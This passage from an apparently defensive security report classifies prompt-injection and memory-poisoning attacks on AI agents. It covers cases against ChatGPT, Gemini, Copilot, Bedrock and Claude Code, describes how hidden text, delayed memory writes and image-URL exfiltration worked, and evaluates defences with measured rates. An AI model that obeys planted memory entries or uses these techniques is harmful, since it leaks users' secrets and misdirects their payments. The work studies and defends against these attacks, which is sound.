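However, much of the disagreement arose before the coders filled in any field. Their lists contained 367 distinct attack records between them, and only 164 appeared on both. The coders often differed over what counted as one attack, which a shorter form would not have solved. A team can reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule for splitting attacks before it starts. Truong-Le and colleagues split two attacks if they differ in mechanism or in how they reach the agent and activate in it, but not if they differ only in wording or in the model tested.

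A taxonomy with fewer fields may also need more categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), another taxonomy of attacks on language models, has 316 end categories under jailbreaking alone. A reviewer has to know such a list well to place an attack in it. Nine questions with two possible answers each can describe 512 kinds of attack without the reviewer having to consult a list.

Models have made the labour of labelling less of a problem. Chang and colleagues had models label 1,049 cases, which cost $0.91 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $25.95 with GPT-5.5. Accuracy varied by dimension, and topic relation was one of the harder ones. In one case, the user wanted to pay a bill, and the payload asked for a separate transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. Luna labelled the attack on-topic because both requests involved a payment, but the human label was off-topic because their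 purposes differed. Chang and colleagues suggest that each operator define the boundary for its own tasks. For the invoice assistant, a useful rule would be to count an attack as on-topic only if it changes the invoice, its recipient or its payment.

The objection justifies a short form for a first review, but not discarding the other fields. The short form should keep five fields: access, context part, what the payload passes for, route and duration, and effect. Access, context part and route depend largely on how the operator built the system, so a reviewer can fill them in without guessing what an attacker will write. For effect, the reviewer can enter the worst action the available tools allow. The attacker chooses what the payload passes for, but the form still needs this field because a defence against planted instructions may not stop forged data. The reviewer should consider all four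 of the field's values for every source an outsider can write to.

The attacker also chooses the trigger, the fragmentation and the relation to the task, and can usually change them without gaining new access. A first review can assume the worst case for all three and leave the details to whoever designs the tests. If an assistant has a single owner, the question of who is affected needs only one answer. If several people share the agent or its memory, the short form should include who is affected as a sixth field.

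## Classifying known incidents

Security researchers carried out most of the documented attacks on the memory of commercial agents, using their own accounts or test systems and telling the vendor before publishing. The table uses the combined scheme to classify five of these demonstrations and one attack that businesses have used on the public. It leaves out fragmentation because each attack used a single payload.

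| Field | ChatGPT | Gemini | Bedrock agent | Microsoft 365 Copilot | MemoryTrap | Recommendation poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Demonstration, 2024 | Demonstration, 2025 | Demonstration, 2025 | Demonstration, 2025 | Demonstration, 2026 | Seen in use, 2026 |
| Attacker's access | Outsider with a web page or document | Outsider with a document | Outsider with a web page | Outsider with a document | Author of a software package whose code can write to storage | Company with a link on a website or in an email |
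| Context part altered | Web page or document, then memory | Document, then memory | Web page, then stored session summary | Document, then memory | Memory files, and text added to every prompt | User's prompt, then memory |
| What the payload passes for | Instruction | Instruction, then trusted data | Instruction | Instruction, then trusted data | Instruction | Instruction, then trusted data |
| Route into storage and duration | Explicit instruction; until deleted | Explicit instruction; until deleted | Summary at the end of the session; up to 365 days | Explicit instruction; until deleted | Script writes the files; until somebody restores them | Explicit instruction; until deleted |
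| Trigger | None | For saving: the user's reply | None | For saving: the user's reply. For acting: a secret in the chat | None | For acting: a question on the company's subject |
| Relation to the user's task | Off-topic | Off-topic when saved, on-topic when used | Off-topic | Off-topic | Off-topic when saved, on-topic when used | Off-topic when saved, on-topic when used |
| Effect | Conversation leaks; task done | False answers about the user | Extra web request leaks a booking; task done | Secret leaks; task done | Insecure advice | Biased recommendation |
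| Who is affected | The user | The user | The user | The user and the employer | The developer and anyone who relies on the code | The user |

The selection leans towards memory attacks, whereas only one of the six public cases that Chang and colleagues label, the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, changes what the agent stores. Another of their cases is a fragmented attack. In 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger used one web page to make the coding agent Devin serve its files from a local web server, and a second page to make it open that server to the internet.

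### Researchers' demonstrations

**ChatGPT.** In May 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. A month later he reported a more serious attack, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the macOS app send the attacker the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in every later conversation. The app sent this text by including it in the address of an invisible image that it fetched from the attacker's server. OpenAI had added a check on such addresses in December 2023, but only to the web version. In September 2024 it fixed the macOS app so that it no longer leaked data this way, but web pages could still write to memory.

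**Gemini.** Google's assistant generally did not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted material, and this restriction seemed to cover the memory tool. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got round it by delaying the write. He uploaded a document containing hidden text and asked for a summary. The hidden text made Gemini end with a question and save false details about him once he answered, because Gemini treated his answer as a request to save them. Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved entries, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

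Rehberger reported the attack to Google in December 2024. Google rated both likelihood and impact as low, and his post records no fix. After an earlier attack that used the same delay to steal data, Google had restricted the links that carried the data out, but Techzine reports that Google did nothing further about the delay itself.

**Amazon Bedrock.** In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel-booking chatbot on Amazon's Bedrock platform. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it and adds the summary to the system instructions for later sessions. In the demonstration, an attacker persuades the user to give the chatbot a link. Hidden text on the linked page imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's own instructions, so the summariser treats part of the page as instructions. Data injection also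 relies on a model mistaking forged structure for real structure, but here the attacker used the forgery to pass off an instruction.

The first session looked normal because the researchers had written the payload for the summariser, not for the model that replied to the user. When the user booked a trip days later, the chatbot made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker by requesting a web address that contained them. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected no other users.

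Unit 42 left Amazon's optional prompt-attack filter off. Amazon replied that turning it on gives effective protection. Unit 42 accepts this for the specific attack and does not call the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. It reports no test with the filter on and no change to the product.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot.** Rehberger used the delay again on Copilot, this time with a biography of Albert Einstein. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Copilot summarised the document and asked whether the answer had helped. Answering either "yes" or "no" made Copilot save a false preference about how to display passwords and codes. Whenever the user later typed a secret, Copilot showed it in a preview that fetched a file from Rehberger's server, and the file's address contained the secret.

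Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed on December 6, 2025, and the leak on March 5, 2026, twenty weeks after Rehberger first reported it. Copilot's memory was on by default, and according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to it left no entries in the audit log. The only sign of a change was a small "Memory updated" notice under the user's message. STAR Labs' vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), gives a severity of 5.3 out of 10 and lists the vulnerability as not exploited. This listing is limited reassurance because customers had no log in which to check for altered memories.

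Microsoft's fixes to Copilot's memory may not have been general. Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed memory attacks on the consumer version of Copilot on December 6, 2025. The same month, the security firm Varonis reported another attack, CoSnitch, in which a page that the user asked Copilot to summarise could write to memory. United Nations University dates Microsoft's patch to August 18, 2026, and says the planted entries survived password changes and moves to a new device. Rehberger thinks the earlier fixes were probably extra guardrails and input filtering, which can stop one payload and miss the next. His ChatGPT payload had also stopped working in July 2024, but he found a workaround.

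These demonstrations show that an attack route existed in a particular product at a particular time. None comes with a success rate, so they can't be compared with benchmark results.

### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a marketing use of memory injection that it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts put whole passages of advertising copy into memory. A free software package supplies the code for the buttons, and its promoters describe the technique as a growth hack.

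A company writes this payload, but it arrives in the user's own prompt, so it is direct prompt injection with the user as the victim. The same is true when a fraudster gets the invoice assistant's owner to paste in a ready-made prompt. Chang and colleagues leave direct user input out of their taxonomy, so their nine dimensions do not cover the one attack in the table that people have used outside a laboratory. A defence that labels web pages as untrusted would also miss it, because the assistant receives the text as the user's request.

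This counts as an attack because the buttons deceived users by promising only a summary. A button that openly said it would add the company to the assistant's memory would fail the membership test, since nobody would be deceived. In one of Microsoft's examples of possible harm, a freelancer asks which invoicing tools others use and keeps getting the same company's product, with no idea why.

The figures are for attempts, and Microsoft did not count how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot, and it says it has added protections there and continues to add more. Fifty is the number of different prompts, and a single prompt could sit behind a button on thousands of pages.

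### Two attacks that one label would merge

The Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot attacks look almost identical. In both, the same researcher hid the payload in a document about Einstein, and the user's reply to a harmless question triggered the write to memory. Both would fall under *Memory* in MITRE's catalogue, and Dash and colleagues would call both conditional command insertion.

The Gemini and Copilot attacks differ in what happens after the false entry is saved. Gemini's false facts affect the answer to any question about them, so a tester who asks the user's age finds the problem at once. Copilot's false preference does nothing until somebody types a secret, so a tester who asks ordinary questions will see nothing wrong. Stopping Copilot from fetching files from unknown servers prevents the theft of the secret even if the entry stays in memory. This wouldn't protect a Gemini user,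 because a false fact does its damage within the conversation.

The combined scheme separates the two by recording both the condition for saving and the condition for acting. Chang and colleagues use a single label for conditionality and are inconsistent about which condition it describes. In discussing the Copilot case, they apply it to the user's reply, which governs saving, but their labelling instructions are to ignore the act of storing and judge the harmful behaviour that follows. The Copilot attack is conditional under both readings, while the Gemini attack is conditional only under the first.

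The Copilot case also shows a weakness in the effect field. Chang and colleagues label the effect as changed content only. The attack makes Copilot call its memory tool, but their labelling rules exclude actions that serve only to change the agent's stored state. A reviewer who reads "content only" will probably expect a wrong answer, not a stolen password. The effect entry should therefore include whether the agent's output can reach an outsider, including through a file or image that the display fetches automatically.

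### A case that is hard to place

MemoryTrap is an attack on Claude Code that researchers at Cisco reported to Anthropic. A developer asks the agent to set up a code repository. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the developer agrees. One package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of npm, the package manager for JavaScript. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project.

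In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt. The script also set up a command that ran before every prompt and added its output to the context. Another change to the developer's settings turned automatic memory back on each time Claude Code started. When the researchers then asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a source file the whole team would share and gave no warning.

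A program wrote the files in this incident, so the write didn't depend on a model misreading anything. That makes it direct memory injection, except that the attacker had no access to the store until the developer approved the installation. OWASP's post on memory instead calls it persistent prompt injection. It could also be classified as ordinary malware, since a script with the developer's permissions could have stolen the key directly, without relying on the agent to give bad advice.

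Anthropic's position is close to this last view. The company treats the user's account on the machine and any script that runs under it as fully trusted, and expects users to vet the packages they install. By that reasoning, the script crossed no security boundary when it changed the memory files.

The membership test classifies MemoryTrap more clearly, as context manipulation delivered by malware. Somebody changed what the model receives in order to mislead it, the advice would have been unlikely otherwise, and the developer would object. An incident report should have separate entries for the malware and the context manipulation, because responders need to restore the altered memory as well as delete the malicious package.

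Anthropic stopped putting user memories in Claude Code's system prompt from version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. Cisco mentions no change to the command that runs before each prompt. In *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can also spread between users and between agents. Cisco's published test shows only an effect that lasts across projects and restarts on a single machine.

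### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals already use the delivery method that MemoryTrap depends on. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a campaign called TrapDoor, which began on May 22, 2026, placed more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, in public repositories for JavaScript, Python and Rust. According to the security firm Socket, the packages steal passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from developers, including those who work on AI. This theft doesn't require a language agent, but a script that can read a developer's keys can usually also rewrite an agent's memory files.

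Attackers can also reach agents through tools made for them. The security company ESET found thousands of malicious tools and tens of thousands of suspicious ones in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. A malicious tool may contain conventional malware, planted text or both, so these totals don't measure how common context manipulation is.

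Google's researchers ran the broadest search for planted text on the web. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They looked for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, which were common because research papers and security articles quote attacks to explain them. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining cases were pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks.

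Google's researchers saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes them attributing most of what they found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, with none of the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages tried to make an agent delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google thought the example it published was unlikely to work. A percentage rise in a small category is also hard to interpret, because a few site owners copying the same text could produce it.

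*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covers research by Proofpoint, which sells email security, and reports that sellers on closed criminal forums now develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect prompt injection. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses*, an automated summary of the same research, gives a starting price of $150 a month and adds that attackers still concentrate on human targets. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them on a victim.

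Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's report on Bedrock, for instance, recommends four of its parent company's products. That is a reason to check the findings, though some are much easier to check than others. Anyone can repeat Google's search, because the archive is public. Microsoft published example prompts, the name of the package that generates them and suggested queries for finding them, so a company can look for the same links in its own mail. Outsiders can't easily verify what Proofpoint saw on closed forums, or how ESET decided that a tool was malicious.

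The evidence shows that businesses try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories and that some web pages carry crude malicious instructions, but it is too weak to estimate how often criminals succeed. It is least informative about hostile email, the invoice assistant's main exposure. Google searched public web pages, and Microsoft searched email traffic for links that open an assistant with a prompt filled in. Neither search would have found a fraudster's message with a false billing address in its body.

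## Matching defences to kinds of attack

A defender can screen a fraudster's email before the model reads it, train the model to resist it, check the action that follows or control what the assistant saves and retrieves. These defences vary widely in cost, and some that catch most planted instructions do nothing against planted facts.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add text to the prompt, such as delimiters around outside material or an instruction to ask the user before any payment. In their 2025 tests on cryptocurrency tasks, Patlan and colleagues found that such prompts greatly weakened prompt injection. Memory injection remained effective, especially when the planted memory resembled something the user might want. One of their sample payloads included a claim that the action was already approved and needed no confirmation.

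A confirmation rule in the prompt is just text, so planted text can contradict it. The same rule is much harder to get around in the mail tool's code, because the tool can block sending until the owner clicks a button.

Weng and colleagues found that warnings work less well when the agent has to read outside text to learn what to do. In the same tests, repeating the user's request after every tool result cut attack success from 28.8% to 18.8%. But it used 14 times as many tokens and reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 92.5% to 75.0%. Simple warnings add little overhead, so an operator may as well keep them, but shouldn't rely on them in a threat model.

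### Detectors

A detector is a program, often a second model, that reads incoming text and flags or removes suspected attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection on attacks that try to plant a payload in memory. They counted false alarms on harmless text and scored payloads with visible markers separately from those without.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Caught with visible markers | Caught without them |
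|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor did best, using a model with 70 billion parameters as the guard, but it missed more than half of the plausible payloads. Its false-alarm rate was only 1%, but because hostile emails are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. If the invoice assistant reads 1,000 emails a month and five of them carry memory attacks, PromptArmor would catch three or four and flag about ten harmless ones, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

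Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining the detectors on memory attacks did not meaningfully improve them. PromptArmor's catch rate fell to 61.6%. PIGuard was a partial exception. After retraining, it caught 46.7% of the plausible payloads, up from 18.3%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%.

A plain false statement is harder still to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company, on questions about a user's past conversations. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that stated it as fact. The exchanges contained no instructions and were not tuned to Aegis. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%.

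Aegis screens every entry before storing it. It refused none of the 360, although it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a standard test set. The full version also flagged 3.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% alongside the 83.2%, but that rate comes from a version without the model-based stage. Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of the same harmless texts. A memory system with that false-alarm rate would refuse to store many ordinary notes about security.

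Karunanidhi argues that better detectors will not solve this problem, because a detector that reads only the entry cannot determine whether the entry is true. To catch a false billing address, a detector would need the correct address. Sharma (2026) proves a similar limit in *SMSR*. For any fixed rule that accepts or rejects a stored entry by its content, an attacker can write a fluent, relevant and false entry that passes. The proof assumes that such an entry exists for every question, and Karunanidhi's experiment makes that assumption plausible.

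Detectors still help against planted instructions. Chang and colleagues tried several defences on their 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases. PromptArmor reduced successful attacks from seven to three, and the agent still completed 90% of its tasks. A small classifier also reduced them to three, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and looks for actions that appear in both runs. It left eight successful attacks, one more than with no defence. This is probably partly because the rewritten payloads are triggered by a particular request and may stay inactive in the second run. With only 40 cases, a difference of one or two attacks could easily be chance.

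### Training the model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,199 requests for blockchain actions, versions of those requests with planted memories, and 3,000 harmless requests. Each example included short reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that showed how to handle the request.

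Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 memory injections (85.1%) to two (1.7%). The agent did what the user wanted despite the attack in 85.1% of runs, up from 44.6%. Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of the same attacks. No other defence tested was nearly as effective.

However, the test covered only one model and tasks that need a single action, and the attacker didn't adapt to the training. An assistant with memory also has to keep following genuine preferences, and a false preference can look exactly like a genuine one. Good results on these tasks don't show that the model could tell them apart.

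Training against one form of attack may not carry over to another. Chang and colleagues also tested Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. None of their 40 original attacks succeeded against it, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones did, the same rate as for GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence. An operator who rents a model usually can't retrain it, so for most readers this defence means choosing a model and testing it again after every update.

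### Controlling the action

Information-flow control does not depend on the model recognising an attack. A lot of later work builds on CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses Willison's idea of splitting the agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send March's invoice to the address in the client's latest email.

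1. A privileged model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the invoice.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. But the email can determine which address the quarantined model returns, and only the policy in the third step can stop the assistant from using that address. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any such policies to study how well the program alone protects the assistant. A buyer therefore needs to ask both whether a product uses this design and which policies it enforces.

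*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that allows outgoing email also allows an email that an injected instruction has filled with private data. CaMeL can block that email because it checks where the contents came from.

This protection leaves the agent unable to do some tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. On Chang and colleagues' harder cases, only one of the 40 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. Strict tracking was also the only defence that stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' tests, with a similar loss in task completion.

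ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues propose, is less strict. It keeps a graph of what the agent has read and done, and a model marks each passage as benign or anomalous. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS traces the values in the proposed action back to the passages they came from. It allows the action if the benign passages alone would support it and the user's request covers it. Otherwise, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee.

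With GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%. The agent still completed 87.5% of its ordinary tasks and used 24% more tokens. When the researchers rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of the defence, attack success rose to 5.9% overall and to 15.0% for attacks through messages from other agents.

However, ARGUS cannot guarantee protection, because it relies on models' judgements. Attack success rose back to 25.0% without the step that marks passages, so most of the protection depends on a model noticing something odd in the text. The model may miss a false address stated plainly in an ordinary-looking email.

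### A label lost in memory

These action checks can miss the effect of an untrusted email when it works through memory, because the agent may save a rule from the email and later treat it as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues describe this as a gap in what the checks cover, not a flaw in the checks themselves.

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) propose a way to close the gap. Their opening example, in which an account number saved on Monday misdirects a payment on Tuesday, resembles the invoice assistant's case.

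SPA attaches a label to every value. The label has two parts: confidentiality, which measures how sensitive the value is, and integrity, which measures how far the system trusts its source. When a value depends on two others, it takes the higher confidentiality and the lower integrity:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and max and min apply when the levels form a simple scale. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum integrity for its inputs, and SPA rejects any plan that would break either limit. A model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, because processing cannot raise integrity.

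The table follows the stranger's false statement about where the owner wants invoices sent. In both versions, the mail tool requires a trusted address, which prevents a wrong delivery on Monday.

| Step | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the mail tool returns the email | The control marks the body as untrusted | The control marks the body as untrusted |
| Monday: a model summarises the session for memory | The store keeps the false preference but has no field for its label | The store keeps the false preference and marks it as untrusted |
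| Thursday: the assistant retrieves the entry | The control treats everything from memory as trusted | The entry comes back with Monday's label |
| Thursday: the assistant tries to send an invoice | The address passes the check, and the invoice goes to the fraudster | The address fails the check, and no invoice goes out |

SPA shows the planning model only a description of each stored entry, such as its format, its purpose and the request that produced it, because labels alone would not protect the plan if this model could read the stored text. On Thursday the model's input shows that a billing preference exists but leaves out the address. The model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, and SPA checks the plan before carrying it out. If the check fails, SPA ends the task without sending the reason back for another attempt, since repeated attempts could eventually produce a plan that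 passes.

If Monday's session also contained a genuine instruction from the owner, the combination rule would make a single summary of the session untrusted, and the assistant could no longer act on that instruction. An operator who uses labels should therefore store material from each source as a separate entry.

### What the tests of SPA show

Girrens and Wang split 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with labels, but the rate was already only 0.3% without them and 0.6% when the planning model could read the stored values. In two of the successes recorded against the labelled version, SPA had rejected the plan.

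The experiment therefore provides very little evidence on whether labels stop delayed attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the AgentDojo attack they used is a weak test of memory. The better argument for SPA is that its design prevents a value that keeps an untrusted label from reaching a tool that requires a trusted one. That argument holds only if the operator has set every tool's limits correctly.

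The labels' effect on task completion is much clearer. They reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 35.3% on the multi-request tasks and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original single-request tasks. SPA rejected about half of all plans, usually because they used a tool's untrusted output in an action that required more trusted data. Many of the rejected plans were for ordinary tasks, and SPA would reject the client's genuine change of address for the same reason as the fraudster's.

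Girrens and Wang suggest letting a specific check raise the integrity of a single value, though they haven't tested it. For example, the system could mark the new address as trusted once the owner has confirmed it by phone. Confirming by phone is a small burden when an assistant sends a few invoices a week, but an agent that handles thousands of supplier changes would need an automatic way to confirm them.

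### Labels between agents

Text can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. The user asked the system to summarise the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address.

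The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats its requests as trusted, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

The proposed protocol sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and passes the source labels along with the values. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the protocol. Giving each agent its own CaMeL therefore stopped almost every attack in the benchmark, but the example shows that it doesn't guarantee security. The protocol made agents less able to complete their tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

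Yedidel Louck makes a broader objection in a 2026 paper that Karunanidhi discusses. An attacker may get a system to replace an untrusted label with a trusted one by having the agent summarise the text, having a trusted tool repeat it or planting several sources that agree. Louck concludes that a system must permanently record an entry's origin when it writes the entry. SPA's rule for summaries follows this principle, but a memory system that works out trust later from an entry's wording or history does not.

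### What enters memory

Dash and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow policy on what the agent may store. For example, the invoice assistant could be allowed to save preferences only from messages the owner typed. The main evidence is that, of the two agents they compared, the one with the more cautious policy stored fewer payloads, but the agents also differed in other ways. The rule is stronger in code than in the prompt, because a program can refuse a write that draws on an email, whereas a model has to interpret the policy each time.

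Signed writes defend against attackers who can access the database directly. In Sharma's SMSR, a trusted server adds a cryptographic signature to each entry, using a secret key to calculate it from the entry's content, session and time. When the agent retrieves memory, it ignores entries without a valid signature. Attacks using unsigned entries succeeded in 93% to 100% of tests without this defence and in none with it.

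Signing each entry would stop the former employee with a working database password, and it adds almost no overhead per entry. It would not stop the stranger's email, because the assistant itself saves the false preference, and the server signs entries that arrive through the normal route without checking whether they are true.

Quarantine covers part of that gap. The program stores new entries from outside sources separately, and retrieval ignores them until somebody confirms them. Dash and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Some attacks work by getting the user to say yes to a harmless question, so the program should ask for confirmation in its own window, outside the conversation, and show the owner the exact entry and its source.

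### What memory returns

A memory system can also store everything and prefer trusted entries when it retrieves. Aegis does this by adding a trust score to a similarity score:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms

Trust is 0.7 for entries from the user's own conversations and 0 for entries from untrusted channels. If the other terms are equal, a planted entry ranks above one of the user's own when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. With the weights that Aegis shipped with (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), that limit is 0.175. The planted entries in Karunanidhi's test had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions. Accuracy was 31.7% with this defence and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

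Raising wₜ to 0.35 and lowering wₛ to 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then tested how this affects useful information from untrusted channels, using a memory with no planted entries in which the correct answers came through such a channel. Retrieval found the correct answer to none of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A setting like this could hide every genuine fact the invoice assistant had learned from a client's email.

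Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in this system. The experiments covered only two weights, so the conclusion rests mainly on arithmetic. A weight large enough to cancel an advantage of 0.32 also pushes a genuine outside entry below the competing trusted ones, unless that entry beats them by more than 0.32. Few outside entries would do so in a memory full of the owner's notes on related subjects.

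Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources. Nobody has tested it yet. A quota might suit an agent that weighs several sources to answer a question, but one false address within the quota is enough to misdirect an invoice.

### A certificate and its assumptions

SMSR has a second part for attackers whose entries carry valid signatures. It retrieves m entries and draws k of them at random. The agent answers from that sample, and a judge model classifies the answer as correct, malicious or neither. The system repeats the whole process several times, and the most common verdict determines which answer the user gets.

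With 20 entries, one of them planted, and samples of five, a sample misses the planted entry with probability 15/20 = 0.75. In five runs, the planted entry can win a majority only if it appears in at least three. The probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

Sharma calls this 10.4% figure a certificate because it holds even if the agent obeys the planted entry every time it sees it. The measured rate over 450 trials was 8.0%. In a separate test, the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent saved the false entry itself. The attack's success rate in that test fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

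The certificate weakens quickly as planted entries accumulate. With two planted entries among the 20, the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. In a smaller memory of 13 entries, three of them planted, 92.7% of attacks succeeded. An outsider may not need to send three emails to plant three entries, because Yang and colleagues found that agents can copy planted content into further entries.

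The assumption about the judge is even more important. Each of Sharma's test scenarios specified a right answer and a malicious one. In a real deployment, the judge would have to decide whether a billing address is malicious, which is the same problem the detectors failed to solve. The vote also applies to answers, so an agent that sends invoices would have to hold back its tool calls until all five runs had finished.

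SMSR makes ten model calls per request instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. A rival method, which compares the model's answers with and without memory, did slightly better in the same setting, with 3.8% of attacks succeeding, but it has no certificate. SMSR is most convincing for a large shared memory in which administrators limit how much each user can write.

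### Removing planted entries

After deleting a planted entry, an operator still has to find whatever the agent derived from it. SPA stores the request that produced each entry, and its plans list every entry they retrieve. An operator who kept the plans could follow these records from the stranger's email to everything the assistant derived from it. Girrens and Wang didn't design or test SPA for this purpose.

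An operator without such records can restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, but will lose the genuine entries saved since. That loss is tolerable if the owner notices the first wrong invoice, but much less so if the false preference has been there for months.

### Defences by kind of attack

A dash in this table means that none of the studies discussed gives a usable result for that combination. "Source labels" means labels that a program keeps in memory and checks before each action.

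| Attack | Prompt warnings | Detector | Training | Source labels | Signed memory writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude instruction in an email | Often work | Partial | Works well in recent models | Work | No effect |
| Instruction that suits the task | Little effect | Partial | Partial | Mostly work | No effect |
| Forged data, such as a false sender | – | No effect | Little effect so far | Work only with strict tracking | No effect |
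| Step added to a stored plan | Partial | – | – | – | Might work if they cover plans |
| Entry written straight into the database | Little effect | Little effect | Worked in one narrow test | Work only if the attacker can't forge labels | Work |
| Command to save something | – | Catches most | – | Should work | No effect |
| False fact saved from an email | – | Catches under half, or none | – | Should work | No effect |
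| Changed tool description | – | – | – | No effect if the planning model reads it | No effect |
| User who tricks the operator's agent | – | – | – | No effect, because they trust the user | No effect |

Source labels cover the most kinds of attack, but they also make the agent fail the most tasks. A small company can get much of their benefit from a fixed rule that the mail tool sends invoices only to addresses the owner has confirmed outside the assistant. This stops a changed address whether it comes from an instruction, a forged sender or a false memory. It doesn't stop a false total on an invoice to the right client, so the owner would still have to check the amounts.

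For the last two rows, the operator still needs to approve changed tool descriptions and use ordinary software to enforce limits such as a maximum discount.

### Checking a vendor's claim

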